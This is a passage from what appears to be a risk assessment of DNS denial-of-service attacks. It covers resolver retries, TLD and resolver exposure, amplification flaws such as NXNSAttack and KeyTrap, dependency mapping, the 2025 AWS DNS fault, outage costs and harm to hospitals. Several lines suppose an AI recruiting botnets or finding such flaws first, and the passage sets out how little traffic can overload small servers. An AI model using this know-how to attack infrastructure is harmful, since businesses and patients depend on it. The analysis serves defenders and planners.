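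The researchers also simulated complete outages by dropping every query to the test domain's two servers. In one test, resolvers had fetched answers with a one-hour TTL just before the outage. Between 35% and 70% of lookups still worked during that hour, and almost none did afterwards. In another test, the resolvers had filled their caches an hour before the outage. About half the lookups worked in the first ten minutes, but only about 3% did an hour later. Those few mostly came from resolvers that were set up to use expired answers when they could get no new ones.

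### What retries gain and cost

Most attacks leave a server able to answer some queries, so it helps to ask again. Suppose each try fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the resolver gives up after n tries. The lookup then succeeds with probability

1 − pⁿ

and causes an average of (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) queries. At 90% loss and five tries, 41% of lookups succeed, and each lookup causes about 4.1 queries where one would normally do.

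Moura and colleagues also tested partial outages by dropping a fixed share of queries at random for an hour. The table compares their results with the formula for five tries.

| Loss | TTL | Success, formula | Success, measured | Queries per lookup, formula | Rise in queries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 97% | 91.5% | 1.9 | not given |
| 75% | 30 minutes | 76% | 81% | 3.1 | 3.5 times |
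| 90% | 30 minutes | 41% | 60% | 4.1 | 8.2 times |
| 90% | 1 minute | 41% | 37% | 4.1 | 8.1 times |

The last row is the fairest test of the formula, because the devices sent queries every ten minutes and a one-minute TTL left almost nothing in the caches. The formula predicts 41% success, close to the measured 37%. With a 30-minute TTL, caching raised success to about 60%. Success stayed at that level for the whole hour, even though every answer cached before the attack had expired by the halfway point, because whenever a retry succeeded, the resolver stored the answer and could use it for another half hour. At 50% loss, the attack added 3.7 percentage points to the failure rate, close to the 3.1 that the formula predicts. The total failure rate was higher because 4.8% of lookups were already failing before the simulated attack.

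The formula predicts load much less accurately. At 90% loss, the servers received about twice as many queries as five tries would cause, partly because two widely used resolver programs send each query six or seven times when no server answers. Many providers also run resolvers in layers, and when one resolver gets no answer, others send the same question and retry it too. During the test, the typical number of resolvers querying the servers for one device rose from one to two, and one device's question reached the servers 286 times.

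Two resolvers that each try up to seven times would send at most 14 queries per lookup, and 7.7 on average. That is close to the measured eightfold rise. But 14 independent tries should succeed 77% of the time, about twice the measured success rate. The devices waited only five seconds for an answer, so many of the later tries probably came too late to help and just added to the load.

This extra load is usually small compared with the attack. A server that loses 90% of its queries is receiving ten times what it can handle, and almost all of that is hostile. But if normal traffic takes up a third of a server's capacity, an eightfold rise would bring genuine queries alone to 2.7 times its capacity. Such a server could stay overloaded for a while after the attackers stopped. Resolvers can reduce the problem by waiting longer before each retry.

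Users notice delays even when lookups succeed. At 90% loss, the median lookup took 1.3 seconds with a one-minute TTL and 0.39 seconds with a 30-minute TTL. A page that needs answers from a dozen domains could become very slow long before it stopped loading.

### Top-level domains

Most TLDs use anycast, as the root does, and their smaller sites are likely to run out of link bandwidth and query capacity first. Anyone looking up names under the overloaded TLD may notice, but users of other TLDs won't. TLD records typically have a TTL of about a day, so about 0.7% of cached records would expire during a complete ten-minute outage.

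Caching protects a TLD less well than it protects the root, because a resolver can only cache what somebody has asked for. The root lists well under 2,000 TLDs, and a busy resolver will have all the popular ones cached. But .com alone has more than 166 million names, and a resolver will have cached referrals for only a small fraction of them.

Let h be the share of lookups for which a resolver has a stored referral when the outage begins. After a time t, the share that still works is about

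h × (1 − t/T)

If h is 90% and T is one day, 89% of lookups still work after ten minutes and 82.5% after two hours. Most of the failures in the first two hours happen immediately and affect rarely visited names, so a small supplier's website might become unreachable right away while a search engine would stay reachable for most people. After a day, almost nothing under the TLD would work except through resolvers that use expired answers.

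An attacker who can keep a flood going for hours can therefore do more harm by targeting a TLD than the root. A TLD's records expire somewhat sooner, caching doesn't protect its many rarely requested names, and it may have far fewer servers. In February 2018, for instance, .nl had eight authoritative servers, only some of which used anycast. A domain holder can't get around the failure by hiring another DNS provider, because resolvers still need the TLD's servers to find the new one.

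### An organisation's own servers

A company that runs two DNS servers in one building will usually run out of link bandwidth or query capacity within seconds of a serious attack. The B root also ran from one site when the root servers were attacked in 2015, and it lost more queries than any other root identity. Resolvers could still ask the 12 other identities, but the company has no such fallback.

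It takes very little traffic to overload such servers. According to Moura and colleagues, a modest computer could handle a root identity's typical load in 2015, which was 30,000 to 60,000 queries per second. If the company's server can handle 180,000 queries per second, at 85 bytes each, it would reach its limit at about 122 Mbps, roughly what Cloudflare thinks a single server can take. Four to 15 machines could send that much at the rates seen in the record attack. Anyone who rents a small botnet can already take such a company offline, so an AI that recruits millions of machines adds almost nothing to the danger.

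The company's own staff may be the last to notice the failure. They often use an internal resolver that can still find the company's servers, so everything looks normal to them. Customers and suppliers can't load its website, and their emails to it are delayed. If the company has set long TTLs, regular visitors may notice nothing for hours while new ones can't reach the site.

Attackers can bypass resolvers' caches by asking for names that don't exist. The resolvers have no stored answers for these names, so they pass every query on to the authoritative servers. *Characterizing Certain DNS DDoS Attacks* (2019) reports that attacks of this kind became a daily occurrence in February 2014, at first mainly against Chinese-owned domains. The queries arrive from the resolvers of ordinary internet providers, so an organisation that blocks the senders also cuts off its real users.

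### Recursive resolvers

The attacks of 2014 also did particular damage to internet providers that weren't the target. A resolver has to remember each question until it gets an answer or gives up, and it has room for only so many. The number it must remember at any moment is

L = λ × W

where λ is the number of questions it passes on per second and W is the average time each one waits. If a resolver passes on 10,000 questions per second and gets answers in 30 milliseconds, it has 300 of them open. If the authoritative servers stop answering and the resolver waits five seconds before giving up, it has 50,000 open. The resolver can then run out of room although its own links are nearly empty and no more questions are coming in than before.

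A resolver can limit how many unanswered queries it allows for any one domain. Without a limit, an attack on a single company's domain can stop an internet provider's customers from looking up any other domain. They notice at once and will probably think their internet connection has failed, since almost nothing loads. Those who know how can get around the problem by switching to a public resolver.

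To disable the DNS for a whole country by attacking resolvers, an attacker would have to flood those of every large provider, as well as the public services that people might switch to. The big public resolvers use anycast, so they spread attack traffic over many sites, as the root servers do. The danger is greatest where one provider serves most of the population from a few machines.

### Flaws that multiply work

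These estimates all assume that each query causes a fairly fixed amount of work. If attackers send q queries per second and each causes w units of work, the server must do q × w units per second. A flaw that raises w a thousandfold makes 1,000 queries per second as much work as a million ordinary ones, so the attacker no longer needs a large botnet.

NXNSAttack, published in 2020, exploited how resolvers follow referrals. A malicious authoritative server could answer a single question with a long list of other servers' names, and the resolver would try to look up all their addresses. This burdened both the resolver and the servers it asked. Resolver developers fixed the flaw by limiting how many names from such a list a resolver looks up.

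KeyTrap, an attack disclosed in 2024, could keep a resolver's processor busy for a long time with a single malicious answer. It abused DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to protect DNS answers against forgery. The standard required resolvers to try every matching key on every signature until one worked, so an answer with m keys and s signatures could require up to m × s checks. Software makers responded by limiting how many checks a resolver makes before it rejects the answer.

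Using software from several vendors helped little against KeyTrap because different programs had followed the same standard. The fixes protect only resolvers whose operators install them. An AI that found a similar flaw before defenders did could do more harm with a few thousand machines than by adding millions to a conventional botnet.

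## Tracing which services depend on the DNS and what an outage costs

A DNS failure can also stop services whose own DNS servers still work. When attackers flooded the DNS provider Dyn in 2016, Pinterest became unreachable because it delivered its pages through Fastly, a content delivery network (CDN) that used Dyn. A CDN keeps copies of web pages on servers close to their readers. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) uses the case to show that a business has to look beyond its own DNS provider to find out what it depends on.

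### Mapping what a service needs

An assessor can map these dependencies in four steps:

1. List every name that must resolve for the service to do its job, including its suppliers' names.
2. Look up who runs the authoritative servers for each name. The DNS publishes this, so anyone can check.
3. Do the same for the companies that those suppliers rely on.
4. Mark each point that has no alternative, and note how long the service could manage without it.

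Suppose an online shop has done this and found the following.

| What the shop needs | DNS provider | If that provider fails |
|---|---|---|
| Its own website | A and B | The other provider answers |
| Its payment firm | A only | Nobody can pay |
| Product pictures from a CDN | C only | Pages load without pictures |
| The parcel carrier's booking system | D only | Staff can book by phone for a day or so |

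Although the shop pays for two DNS providers, its payment firm relies only on A. If A fails, customers can still fill their baskets but can't pay. The shop needs to add a second payment firm that doesn't depend on A or persuade its current one to add another DNS provider.

The last column matters as much as the others, because a dependency does little harm if the service can work without it. Kashaf and colleagues found that 21 of the 23 smart-home companies they studied used an outside DNS provider. Thirteen of those 21 had products that could fall back on working locally, so an outage would have disabled only the other eight.

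Sharing a provider with the payment firm can be better for the shop itself. Suppose every DNS provider is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and the shop uses only A for its website. If the payment firm also uses A, the shop loses 0.1% of its selling time. If the payment firm uses C instead, a failure at either provider stops sales, so the shop loses about 0.2%. But when a shared provider fails, thousands of other shops fail at the same moment. Concentration is therefore mainly a danger to the economy as a whole, and individual businesses have little reason to reduce it.

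Kashaf and colleagues measure a provider's importance in two ways. Its concentration is the number of websites that use it, directly or through another company. Its impact is the number of websites that would lose a service they need if the provider failed. If six shops use provider A, four of them exclusively, and three other shops use a payment firm that relies on A alone, then A has a concentration of nine and an impact of seven. A shop that depends on A both directly and through another company counts once.

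Surveys done from outside a service always miss some of its dependencies. Kashaf and colleagues examined only websites' landing pages, from one location on the US East Coast. If a shop's server contacts the payment firm directly rather than through the customer's browser, a survey like theirs will miss the connection. The shop's own engineers can find it by blocking the supplier's domain name on a test system and checking what stops working.

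### What websites learned from the attack on Dyn

Most of Dyn's customers did not change their DNS providers after the attack. Haq, claffy and colleagues (*No Time for Downtime*, 2022) followed about 106,000 domains that had used Dyn the day before the attack. Some 89,000 of them had no other DNS provider, and within 20 days 1,361 of these, about 1.5%, had added one. Another 1,836 domains left Dyn, though a domain that swaps one sole provider for another is still exposed to an outage at a single provider.

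Popular websites reacted more often. Of Dyn's customers among the 100 most popular sites, 42.9% added a provider or left Dyn. That equals three in seven, so the group may have been very small. Haq and colleagues stopped counting after 20 days because Oracle's plan to buy Dyn then became public, which gave customers another reason to leave. Some customers may have added a second provider after the count ended.

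Kashaf and colleagues studied the 100,000 most popular websites of 2016 in that year and again in 2020. Their results suggest that few stopped depending on a single outside DNS provider. The share that depended on one rose by 4.7 percentage points. About 10.7% of the websites switched from running their own DNS to using a single provider, while 6% did the reverse. An outage at the three largest providers could have disabled 29.3% of the websites in 2016 and 40% in 2020. The number of providers it took to serve 80% of the websites fell from 2,705 to 54.

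In 2020, 85% of the top 100,000 sites on a list of popular sites each relied on a single outside DNS provider, compared with 28% of the top 100. An attack on a large provider would therefore hit many small businesses harder than the most famous sites.

Part of the cause was technical. According to Kashaf and colleagues, Cloudflare required its customers' DNS traffic to pass through its own network, so they couldn't register a second provider. Cloudflare served 24% of the websites, and nearly all of those depended on it alone. A provider of that size runs many servers, though, and may well withstand a flood that would overwhelm two small providers together.

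Counting indirect dependence makes the figures much higher, but it can overstate the effect of an outage. DigiCert, which issues the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, relied on a DNS provider called DNSMadeEasy. Counting this connection raises the share of websites that depend on DNSMadeEasy from 1% to 25%. The connection matters when a browser asks DigiCert whether a certificate has been cancelled. Many browsers load the page anyway if they get no reply, so a failure at DNSMadeEasy would have disabled far fewer than 25% of websites.

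*A First Look at the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (Wang, MacMillan and colleagues, 2021) found much the same concentration a year later. Of the 10,000 most popular domains, 75.8% had all their DNS servers with one organisation. Cloudflare was the sole provider for 22.6% and Amazon for 18.7%. The 75.8% includes companies such as Google that run their own DNS, so not all of these domains depend on an outside provider. Netflix, which had gone down in the Dyn outage, had all four of its DNS servers at Amazon by then. Twitter, which had also gone down, had split its ten between Amazon and Dyn.

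The newest figures cover web hosting, meaning the machines that visitors reach after a successful DNS lookup. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) traced about 1.4 million website address records from January 2026 to the networks that own the addresses. Cloudflare had 40.0% of the records and Amazon 16.9%. A site can use one company for hosting and another for DNS, so this is good evidence that hosting is concentrated but only weak evidence about the DNS. The figures also give extra weight to sites with several addresses.

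Global averages can also mislead an assessor who is worried about one country. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Ruth and colleagues, 2024) found that, apart from Cloudflare and Amazon, regional providers often shape a country's concentration more than global ones do. An attack on a company little known abroad could disable much of a small country's web.

### Government services in six countries

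In *Assessing Resilience in Authoritative DNS Infrastructure Supporting Government Services*, Septiadi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined about 7,300 government domains using data they collected in November 2025. They scored each domain from 1 to 5 on 18 criteria, such as who owns its DNS servers, how many there are, whether they use anycast and whether DNSSEC protects their answers against forgery, then averaged the scores.

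The United States had the highest mean score, 3.5, followed by Brazil with 3.3. Australia, France and Indonesia scored around 3 and the United Kingdom about 2.8. British domains fell into three clusters, the weakest at about 1.5, so the national average is a poor guide to any particular department's score.

In Australia, 240 of 273 domains (88%) ran their primary server, which holds the master copy of the records, as a single instance. A domain can stay reachable for some time after its primary fails, because resolvers get their answers from authoritative servers that have copies of the records. But many domains in all six countries ran their primary and authoritative servers on the same address, so one flood can overwhelm both. It is more worrying that 57 Australian domains (21%) had only two authoritative servers, each running as a single instance.

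The scores are a poor guide to how a domain would withstand a DDoS attack, because they also include points for other things. A state-owned server gets 5 points, and one owned by a large foreign cloud company gets 3. That makes sense for a government that fears foreign pressure. But the 37 Australian domains on state-owned primary servers all had a single instance without anycast, while the 33 on Cloudflare's had three instances with anycast. The Cloudflare servers would almost certainly survive a larger flood. The American lead also comes partly from DNSSEC, which 80% of the US domains used but which doesn't help a server handle more queries.

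Scoring each domain separately also hides how many services depend on it. Brazil's 41 listed services share two domains, so an attacker who disabled one could stop a large part of the government's online services. The United Kingdom spreads 5,548 services over 5,475 domains. That separation gives little protection if many of the domains share a provider, which the scores don't take into account. Septiadi and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested the scores against real outages.

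### How a DNS fault spread through Amazon's cloud

The clearest recent example of a spreading failure was accidental. On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, lost a single DNS record in its Northern Virginia region. Slack, Snapchat and many other services had trouble for much of the day. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) put the disruption at over 15 hours.

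The record belonged to DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's other services use. It listed the addresses of the machines that accept connections to the database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly drew up new lists, called plans, and three copies of another program applied them. One copy fell far behind while applying an old plan, and meanwhile a second copy applied a newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked beforehand that its plan was newer than the one in place, but by then the check was out of date. The second copy deleted the old plan as well, which left the record with no addresses. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it manually.

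| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 h 00 min | The record is empty and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 0 h 50 min | Engineers identify the DNS as the cause |
| 2 h 37 min | Engineers restore the record |
| 2 h 52 min | The last cached records expire and customers can connect again |
| 5 h 40 min | New virtual machines start again, though many requests still fail |
| 9 h 48 min | Engineers stop the system from removing healthy capacity |
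| 14 h 32 min | AWS considers the event over |
| 28 h 17 min | The last affected data-analysis clusters return |

The DNS fault took up only 18% of the 14.5-hour outage. The rest came from systems that struggled to recover afterward. AWS manages its physical servers through temporary leases, which a control system renews every few minutes. That system needed DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the fault. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers slowed incoming work and restarted machines until the queue cleared.

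New virtual machines could then start, but some had no working connection at first because of a backlog of network settings. These machines alternately failed and passed automatic health checks, which kept removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back. Virtual machines started before the fault stayed healthy throughout. A company that needed no new virtual machines and didn't use DynamoDB might have noticed very little.

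Some of the dependencies were hard to foresee. For about an hour and a half, customers of AWS's Redshift database in every region couldn't run queries under certain user accounts, because Redshift checked those accounts in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but one of its systems received invalid data and blocked customers from opening support cases for almost three hours. An ordinary dependency map would probably have marked the support centre as safe, because it had a backup region that was running.

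A DDoS attack on a DNS provider would have several of the same effects. Machines would keep running but users could not find them, companies' services would fail because of suppliers they had never heard of, and recovery could take longer than the attack. In 2019, an eight-hour DDoS attack hit Amazon's DNS service. Kashaf and colleagues report that it disrupted other Amazon services and outside companies that relied on them, including the cloud company Digital Ocean.

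But an empty record differs from an overloaded server in ways that matter to a forecast. AWS's DNS servers were working and promptly gave a wrong answer, so asking again was useless. Some resolvers use expired answers when they can't get new ones, but that didn't help because they had received a new answer. In a flood, the records stay correct and some queries usually get through, so retries and caches limit the disruption. On the other hand, AWS's engineers could end the DNS fault by correcting the record, and nobody was trying to break it again, whereas attackers can come back, as they did twice with Dyn.

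The AWS fault also affected one service in one region, whereas a successful flood could disable every domain at a large provider. The outage is therefore good evidence of how a failure spreads, but a poor guide to an attack's initial reach.

Caching can make a wrong answer last longer. In 2016 GlobalSign, another company that issues certificates, mistakenly marked valid ones as cancelled. Some websites were unreachable for more than a week because browsers and other software had stored the false reports.

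### Putting a price on an outage

The usual estimate of what an outage costs a business is

loss = r × t × s + c

where r is its revenue per hour, t is the length of the outage in hours, s is the share of sales it never recovers, and c is the cost of recovery, such as overtime and refunds. Take a shop that earns $20,000 an hour and spends $10,000 on recovery.

| Length of outage | Share never recovered | Lost sales | Total loss |
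|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 hours | 20% | $10,400 | $20,400 |
| 14.5 hours | 20% | $58,000 | $68,000 |
| 14.5 hours | 50% | $145,000 | $155,000 |
| 72 hours | 50% | $720,000 | $730,000 |

The first two rows use the lengths of the DNS fault and of the whole AWS event. Applying the longer one to every AWS customer would more than triple the estimated loss for a shop that only needed the database. The share of sales never recovered is harder to estimate. Someone who wants a sofa will probably come back the next day, but someone who needed a taxi home won't. The AWS fault began shortly before midnight in California and at 7:48 in the morning in London, so using average hourly revenue would overstate the loss for some businesses and understate it for others.

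Lost revenue is also larger than lost profit. If the shop pays 60% of the sale price for its goods, it loses only the other 40% when it misses a sale, because it still has the goods.

Totals for a whole economy are easier to get wrong, because one missed sale reduces several companies' revenue. Suppose a customer doesn't spend $100 at a shop, which would have passed $60 on to a wholesaler and $3 to its payment firm. If all three report their lost revenue, the total is $163, although the customer kept only $100. If the customer bought the same thing from a competitor, the shop still lost a sale, but the economy lost almost nothing. Adding an insurer's payout to the loss it covers also counts the same money twice.

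Insurers have to make the same choices when they model attacks that have never happened. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has modelled a systemic attack of this kind, and such a total can be much larger than an estimate for a real outage without assuming that more companies fail. Suppose one estimate uses the 14.5 hours of the AWS outage, assumes that businesses never recover 20% of their sales and counts each sale once. Another assumes five days and 50%, and adds up every company's lost revenue as in the example above. Leaving recovery costs aside, the second total is

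(120 / 14.5) × (50 / 20) × (163 / 100) ≈ 34

times the first. The longer duration accounts for a factor of about eight. An assessor should therefore bring two estimates to the same duration and the same way of counting before comparing them. It also helps to check whether a model adds up several years of slower growth, since estimates for real outages usually stop after days or weeks.

World output is around $300 billion a day, which gives a rough check on very large damage figures. Amodei's warning mentioned damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The low end of that range equals most of a day's output worldwide, or 5% of output for about two weeks. His figure was for a takeover of the whole internet, which would include the cost of cleaning or replacing many machines. A DNS outage alone would have to be both very wide and far longer than any so far to cost as much.

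### Outages that last for days

The hourly loss from a short DNS outage is a poor guide to the loss from one that lasts several days. On the first day, many businesses can keep working with what they have. Shops sell the stock on their shelves, staff write orders on paper, and resolvers still hold some answers with long TTLs. After two days, the cached answers from the root and the TLDs have expired, shops need new stock, and someone has to type in all the paper orders. Small firms may run out of cash. The loss per hour could then rise steeply, but no past outage shows when or by how much, because nobody has seen a large part of the DNS fail for several days.

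It could also fall as companies moved to other DNS providers, agreed on temporary arrangements with their suppliers and took orders by phone. Those whose TLD still worked could change providers within hours or a few days, depending on their TTLs. Companies would do this much more readily in an outage with no end in sight than in one they expected to be over by evening, which may be one reason so few of Dyn's customers did.

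Recovery is just as uncertain. AWS needed about 12 hours to get back to normal after a DNS fault of less than three hours, but recovery time wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the fault. The queue of expired leases stops growing once every lease has run out, while other backlogs, such as unpaid invoices and undelivered messages, would keep growing for as long as the fault lasted. Almost everything outside the company was also functioning normally while AWS's engineers worked. If several providers failed together, each might need tools or suppliers that depended on one of the others, and no outage so far has tested whether they could restart then.

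## Estimating the harm to hospitals and emergency care

A DDoS attack cut Singapore's public hospitals off from the internet for seven hours in November 2023, but doctors could still open patients' records. A hospital that rents its record system from a cloud provider might have lost access to it within minutes. The harm a DNS outage does to patients therefore depends on where each hospital keeps its systems and how long staff can manage without the ones they lose.

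### What a hospital looks up outside its walls

Computers inside a hospital also find each other by name. A ward computer that needs the laboratory system queries the hospital's own resolver for that system's address. If the resolver holds the internal names, it can answer without contacting outside servers. The table shows a typical division, but hospitals differ, so each has to check its own systems.

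| Function | Can keep working on the internal network | Usually needs outside lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | A record system on the hospital's own servers | Cloud-hosted records, records from other hospitals, staff logging in from home |
| Laboratory results | Analysers and an on-site results system | Results from outside laboratories |
| Imaging | Scanners and an on-site image archive | Sending scans to specialists elsewhere |
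| Prescriptions | Drug charts and dispensing on the wards | Electronic prescriptions to pharmacies outside |
| Telephones | Desk phones on the hospital's own exchange | Phone services that an outside company runs over the internet, email, messaging |
| Ambulance dispatch | Radio and a dispatch system in the control room | Online maps, patient details sent ahead, requests to transfer patients |

The systems in the middle column can still fail if staff log in to them through an outside identity service. Some connections in the right-hand column would keep working because engineers set them up with fixed IP addresses.

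A Microsoft outage in November 2026 had similar effects, because hospitals lost an outside service while their own equipment kept running. According to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts* (2026), hundreds of British hospitals and GP surgeries couldn't confirm appointments or open patient information. Unity Health Toronto declared an internal emergency because its email had failed. Some hospitals in the United Arab Emirates lost online booking, email and Teams. Microsoft blamed its own technical and network-capacity problem, not an attack. Most of these effects were administrative, but doctors who can't open a patient's information may have to treat them without it.

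### The attacks on Singapore and Boston

Synapxe, the agency that runs the hospitals' computer systems, gives the fullest account of the Singapore attack in *Internet connectivity for Public Healthcare Institutions affected by Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) attack* (2023). Its staff detected the surge in traffic at 9:15 in the morning. The traffic got past a service meant to block it and overwhelmed the firewall behind that service. By 9:20 websites, email and staff productivity tools were unreachable. Connections began to return at 4:30 in the afternoon, and most services were back by 5:15. Mothership (2023) reported that the outage affected all three of the country's public hospital groups.

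Patient records and other critical clinical systems stayed available throughout. Synapxe said that patient care "was not compromised", and *Lessons From Seven-Hour Disruption To Websites of Major Public Healthcare Institutions* (2023), from Singapore's Ministry of Health, repeats this. Both organisations were responsible for the service, and neither gave figures on delays or patients' outcomes. Still, the attack is good evidence that a hospital group can keep its main clinical systems running without the internet for a working day.

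Losing the internet is worse for hospitals than losing the DNS, because even connections that use numerical addresses stop. But in Singapore only the hospitals were cut off, while a wide DNS outage would also cause trouble for pharmacies, outside laboratories and staff at home.

The attack on Boston Children's Hospital in 2014 lasted longer. Activists were angry about the hospital's part in a custody dispute over a teenage patient. Nigrin, then the hospital's chief information officer, recounts in *When Hacktivists Attack Your Hospital* that a small DDoS attack began about three weeks after the first threats. When staff adjusted the network, the attackers changed tactics or sent more traffic. A week later, over the Easter weekend, the traffic rose massively and the hospital brought in a company to filter it. Nigrin's team had already planned how to "go dark", or deliberately disconnect the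 hospital from the internet.

WBUR's *Lessons From Boston Children's* (2014) reports that the attack subsided after about a week, but the hospital took three weeks to restore its public websites, according to Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity cold war is on*. Nigrin later wrote that such attacks can clearly harm patient care (quoted in Radware's *DDoS Case Study*). The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the attack harmed any patients in Boston.

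The attacker who targeted Boston Children's Hospital controlled 40,000 routers, according to the US Justice Department's account in Healthcare Innovation's *Six Lessons From Boston Children's 'Hacktivist' Attack*. That is about 2% of the Kimwolf botnet's peak size. A botnet of millions of devices matters to hospitals mainly because it could disconnect many of them at once, or a DNS provider they share.

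### Hospitals that lost their internal systems

Several American hospitals lost far more in 2026, when attackers got inside their networks. In February a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* that the center closed all 35 of its clinics and cancelled elective procedures. Its emergency rooms stayed open, and doctors worked with pen and paper. The center had shut down all its computer systems as a precaution, so the outage was wider than the damage the attackers did directly.

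Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts discovered an attack on 6 April. Four days later it was still diverting ambulances, its laboratory was slow and its pharmacies couldn't fill prescriptions, but surgery continued as scheduled. Hughes, in *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare*, reports that the hospital expected to work on paper for another two weeks. In September an outage at a small Missouri hospital disrupted records, scan transfers and the routing of emergency patients, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri's Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026). The hospital had not confirmed that ransomware was the cause.

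### What the CrowdStrike failure can tell an assessor

The widest measurement of hospital outages followed an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already monitoring American hospitals from outside to detect ransomware, and they reported the disruption in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). They scanned the hospitals' public IP addresses every three hours and counted how many responded. They also tested the web interfaces through which other software requests patient records. They classed a hospital as disrupted if the number of responding addresses differed from its two-week average by at least two standard deviations, or if its records interface stopped responding.

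By these measures, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had disruptions. The researchers identified 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 directly affected patient care, including systems for viewing records and scans and for monitoring unborn babies. Another 631 were irrelevant to care or couldn't be identified. About 58% of the outages ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days. These percentages fit the 553 hospitals that the address scans found. They can't refer to all 1,098 services, because the 58% represents 321 recoveries, which would be only 29% of the services.

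The study measured whether systems responded, not what happened to patients. The researchers couldn't confirm with each hospital's doctors that an unresponsive system was unusable, and they covered only organisations that use Epic's record software. Their method also had difficulty detecting cloud-hosted services, which a DNS outage would probably affect most. The address scans would miss a failure of DNS alone, since they don't look up names.

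Recovery would also differ. After the CrowdStrike update, someone had to repair each crashed computer by hand. In a DNS outage the computers keep running, and most could work normally again soon after lookups resumed.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The strongest evidence that computer failures kill patients comes from Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces*. They linked ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. They estimated the change in the death rate as

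D = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A₁ is the share of patients who died in hospital among those already there when an attack began, and A₀ is the share among patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks. C₁ and C₀ are the same shares at unattacked hospitals elsewhere in the state. Even without an attack, people still in hospital tend to be sicker than those who have left. Subtracting C₁ − C₀ from A₁ − A₀ removes this effect. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness and other characteristics.

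In their supplement, Neprash and colleagues estimate D at 1.27 percentage points, a 34% rise on an average death rate of 3.74%. When they used hospitals that were attacked later for comparison, the estimate was 1.40 points, a 38% rise on 3.64%. The standard error of the first estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from a tenth to more than half of the average death rate. Without the two largest attacks, the estimate was 1.15 points, and its interval just includes zero.

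An earlier version of the study, also called *Hacked to Pieces* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay), found a smaller rise of 20.7% with the first comparison group, so the result is sensitive to the method of analysis. The earlier version found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. It did find disruption that could plausibly explain harm to patients. In the first week of an attack, hospitals received 26% fewer emergency patients by ambulance, and their Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. Patient numbers returned to normal within two to three weeks.

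Evidence conflicts on whether an attack on one hospital harms patients at neighbouring hospitals. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already admitted to the neighbouring hospitals. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, includes a study of cardiac arrests near an attacked hospital, which found that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The 4.5% figure could come from very few patients, since one survivor in 22 would produce it. Both findings could be right, because crowding may do much more harm to people in cardiac arrest than to patients already recovering on a ward.

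Straw and colleagues also collected reports of harm from Reddit, including posts by staff who said that patients had died while phones or door locks weren't working. Nobody has verified these posts. Official counts probably miss some harm because attacks often disable the system staff use to report it. The review shows which patients are at risk, such as those with strokes, major injuries or cancer, but not how often attacks harm them.

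### Why the death rates don't transfer to a DNS outage

An estimate of deaths from a DNS outage would have almost no meaning if it were based on the 1.27-point rise, which would give 1,270 extra deaths in a country with 100,000 hospital patients. Ransomware disables systems inside the hospital, and *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average time that hospitals then spend on emergency procedures at more than 24 days. Most DDoS attacks end within ten minutes, and 24 days is about 3,500 times as long.

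The comparison could also understate one danger. When ransomware hits one hospital, nearby hospitals can usually take its patients. If a DNS outage disabled the same cloud record system at every hospital in a region, diverting ambulances within the region would not help.

A more useful estimate starts with the patients who can't wait:

extra deaths = a × t × f × r

Here a is the number of time-critical patients arriving per hour, t is the length of the outage in hours, f is the share of those patients whose treatment the outage dangerously delays, and r is the added risk of death for each delayed patient. Suppose a region receives 20 time-critical patients an hour, 5% suffer a dangerous delay, and the delay adds 10 percentage points to their risk of death. A seven-hour outage would then cause 0.7 deaths on average. If the outage lasted three days and f rose to 20% as staff tired and backlogs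 grew, it would cause about 29 deaths. These inputs are invented, and none of the studies above measured f or r for a DNS outage. The formula also leaves out patients whose condition worsens later because they missed a test or a prescription.

| Length of outage | Plausible danger to patients | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Very little, unless an urgent call or scan fails at the wrong moment | Inference |
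| Several hours | Little where clinical systems are on site; real for stroke or heart patients where records, scans or phones depend on outside services | Singapore's official account, for on-site systems only |
| One to three days | Missed medicines, late outside results, interrupted care at home | Inference from anecdotes about ransomware |
| A week or more | Delayed cancer treatment, crowded emergency departments, probably some deaths | Ransomware studies, which involved worse failures inside the hospital |

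An outage of several hours could endanger patients at a badly prepared hospital, while a well-prepared one might manage for a day or more. The evidence is too weak to set a single threshold.

### A plan for working without the internet

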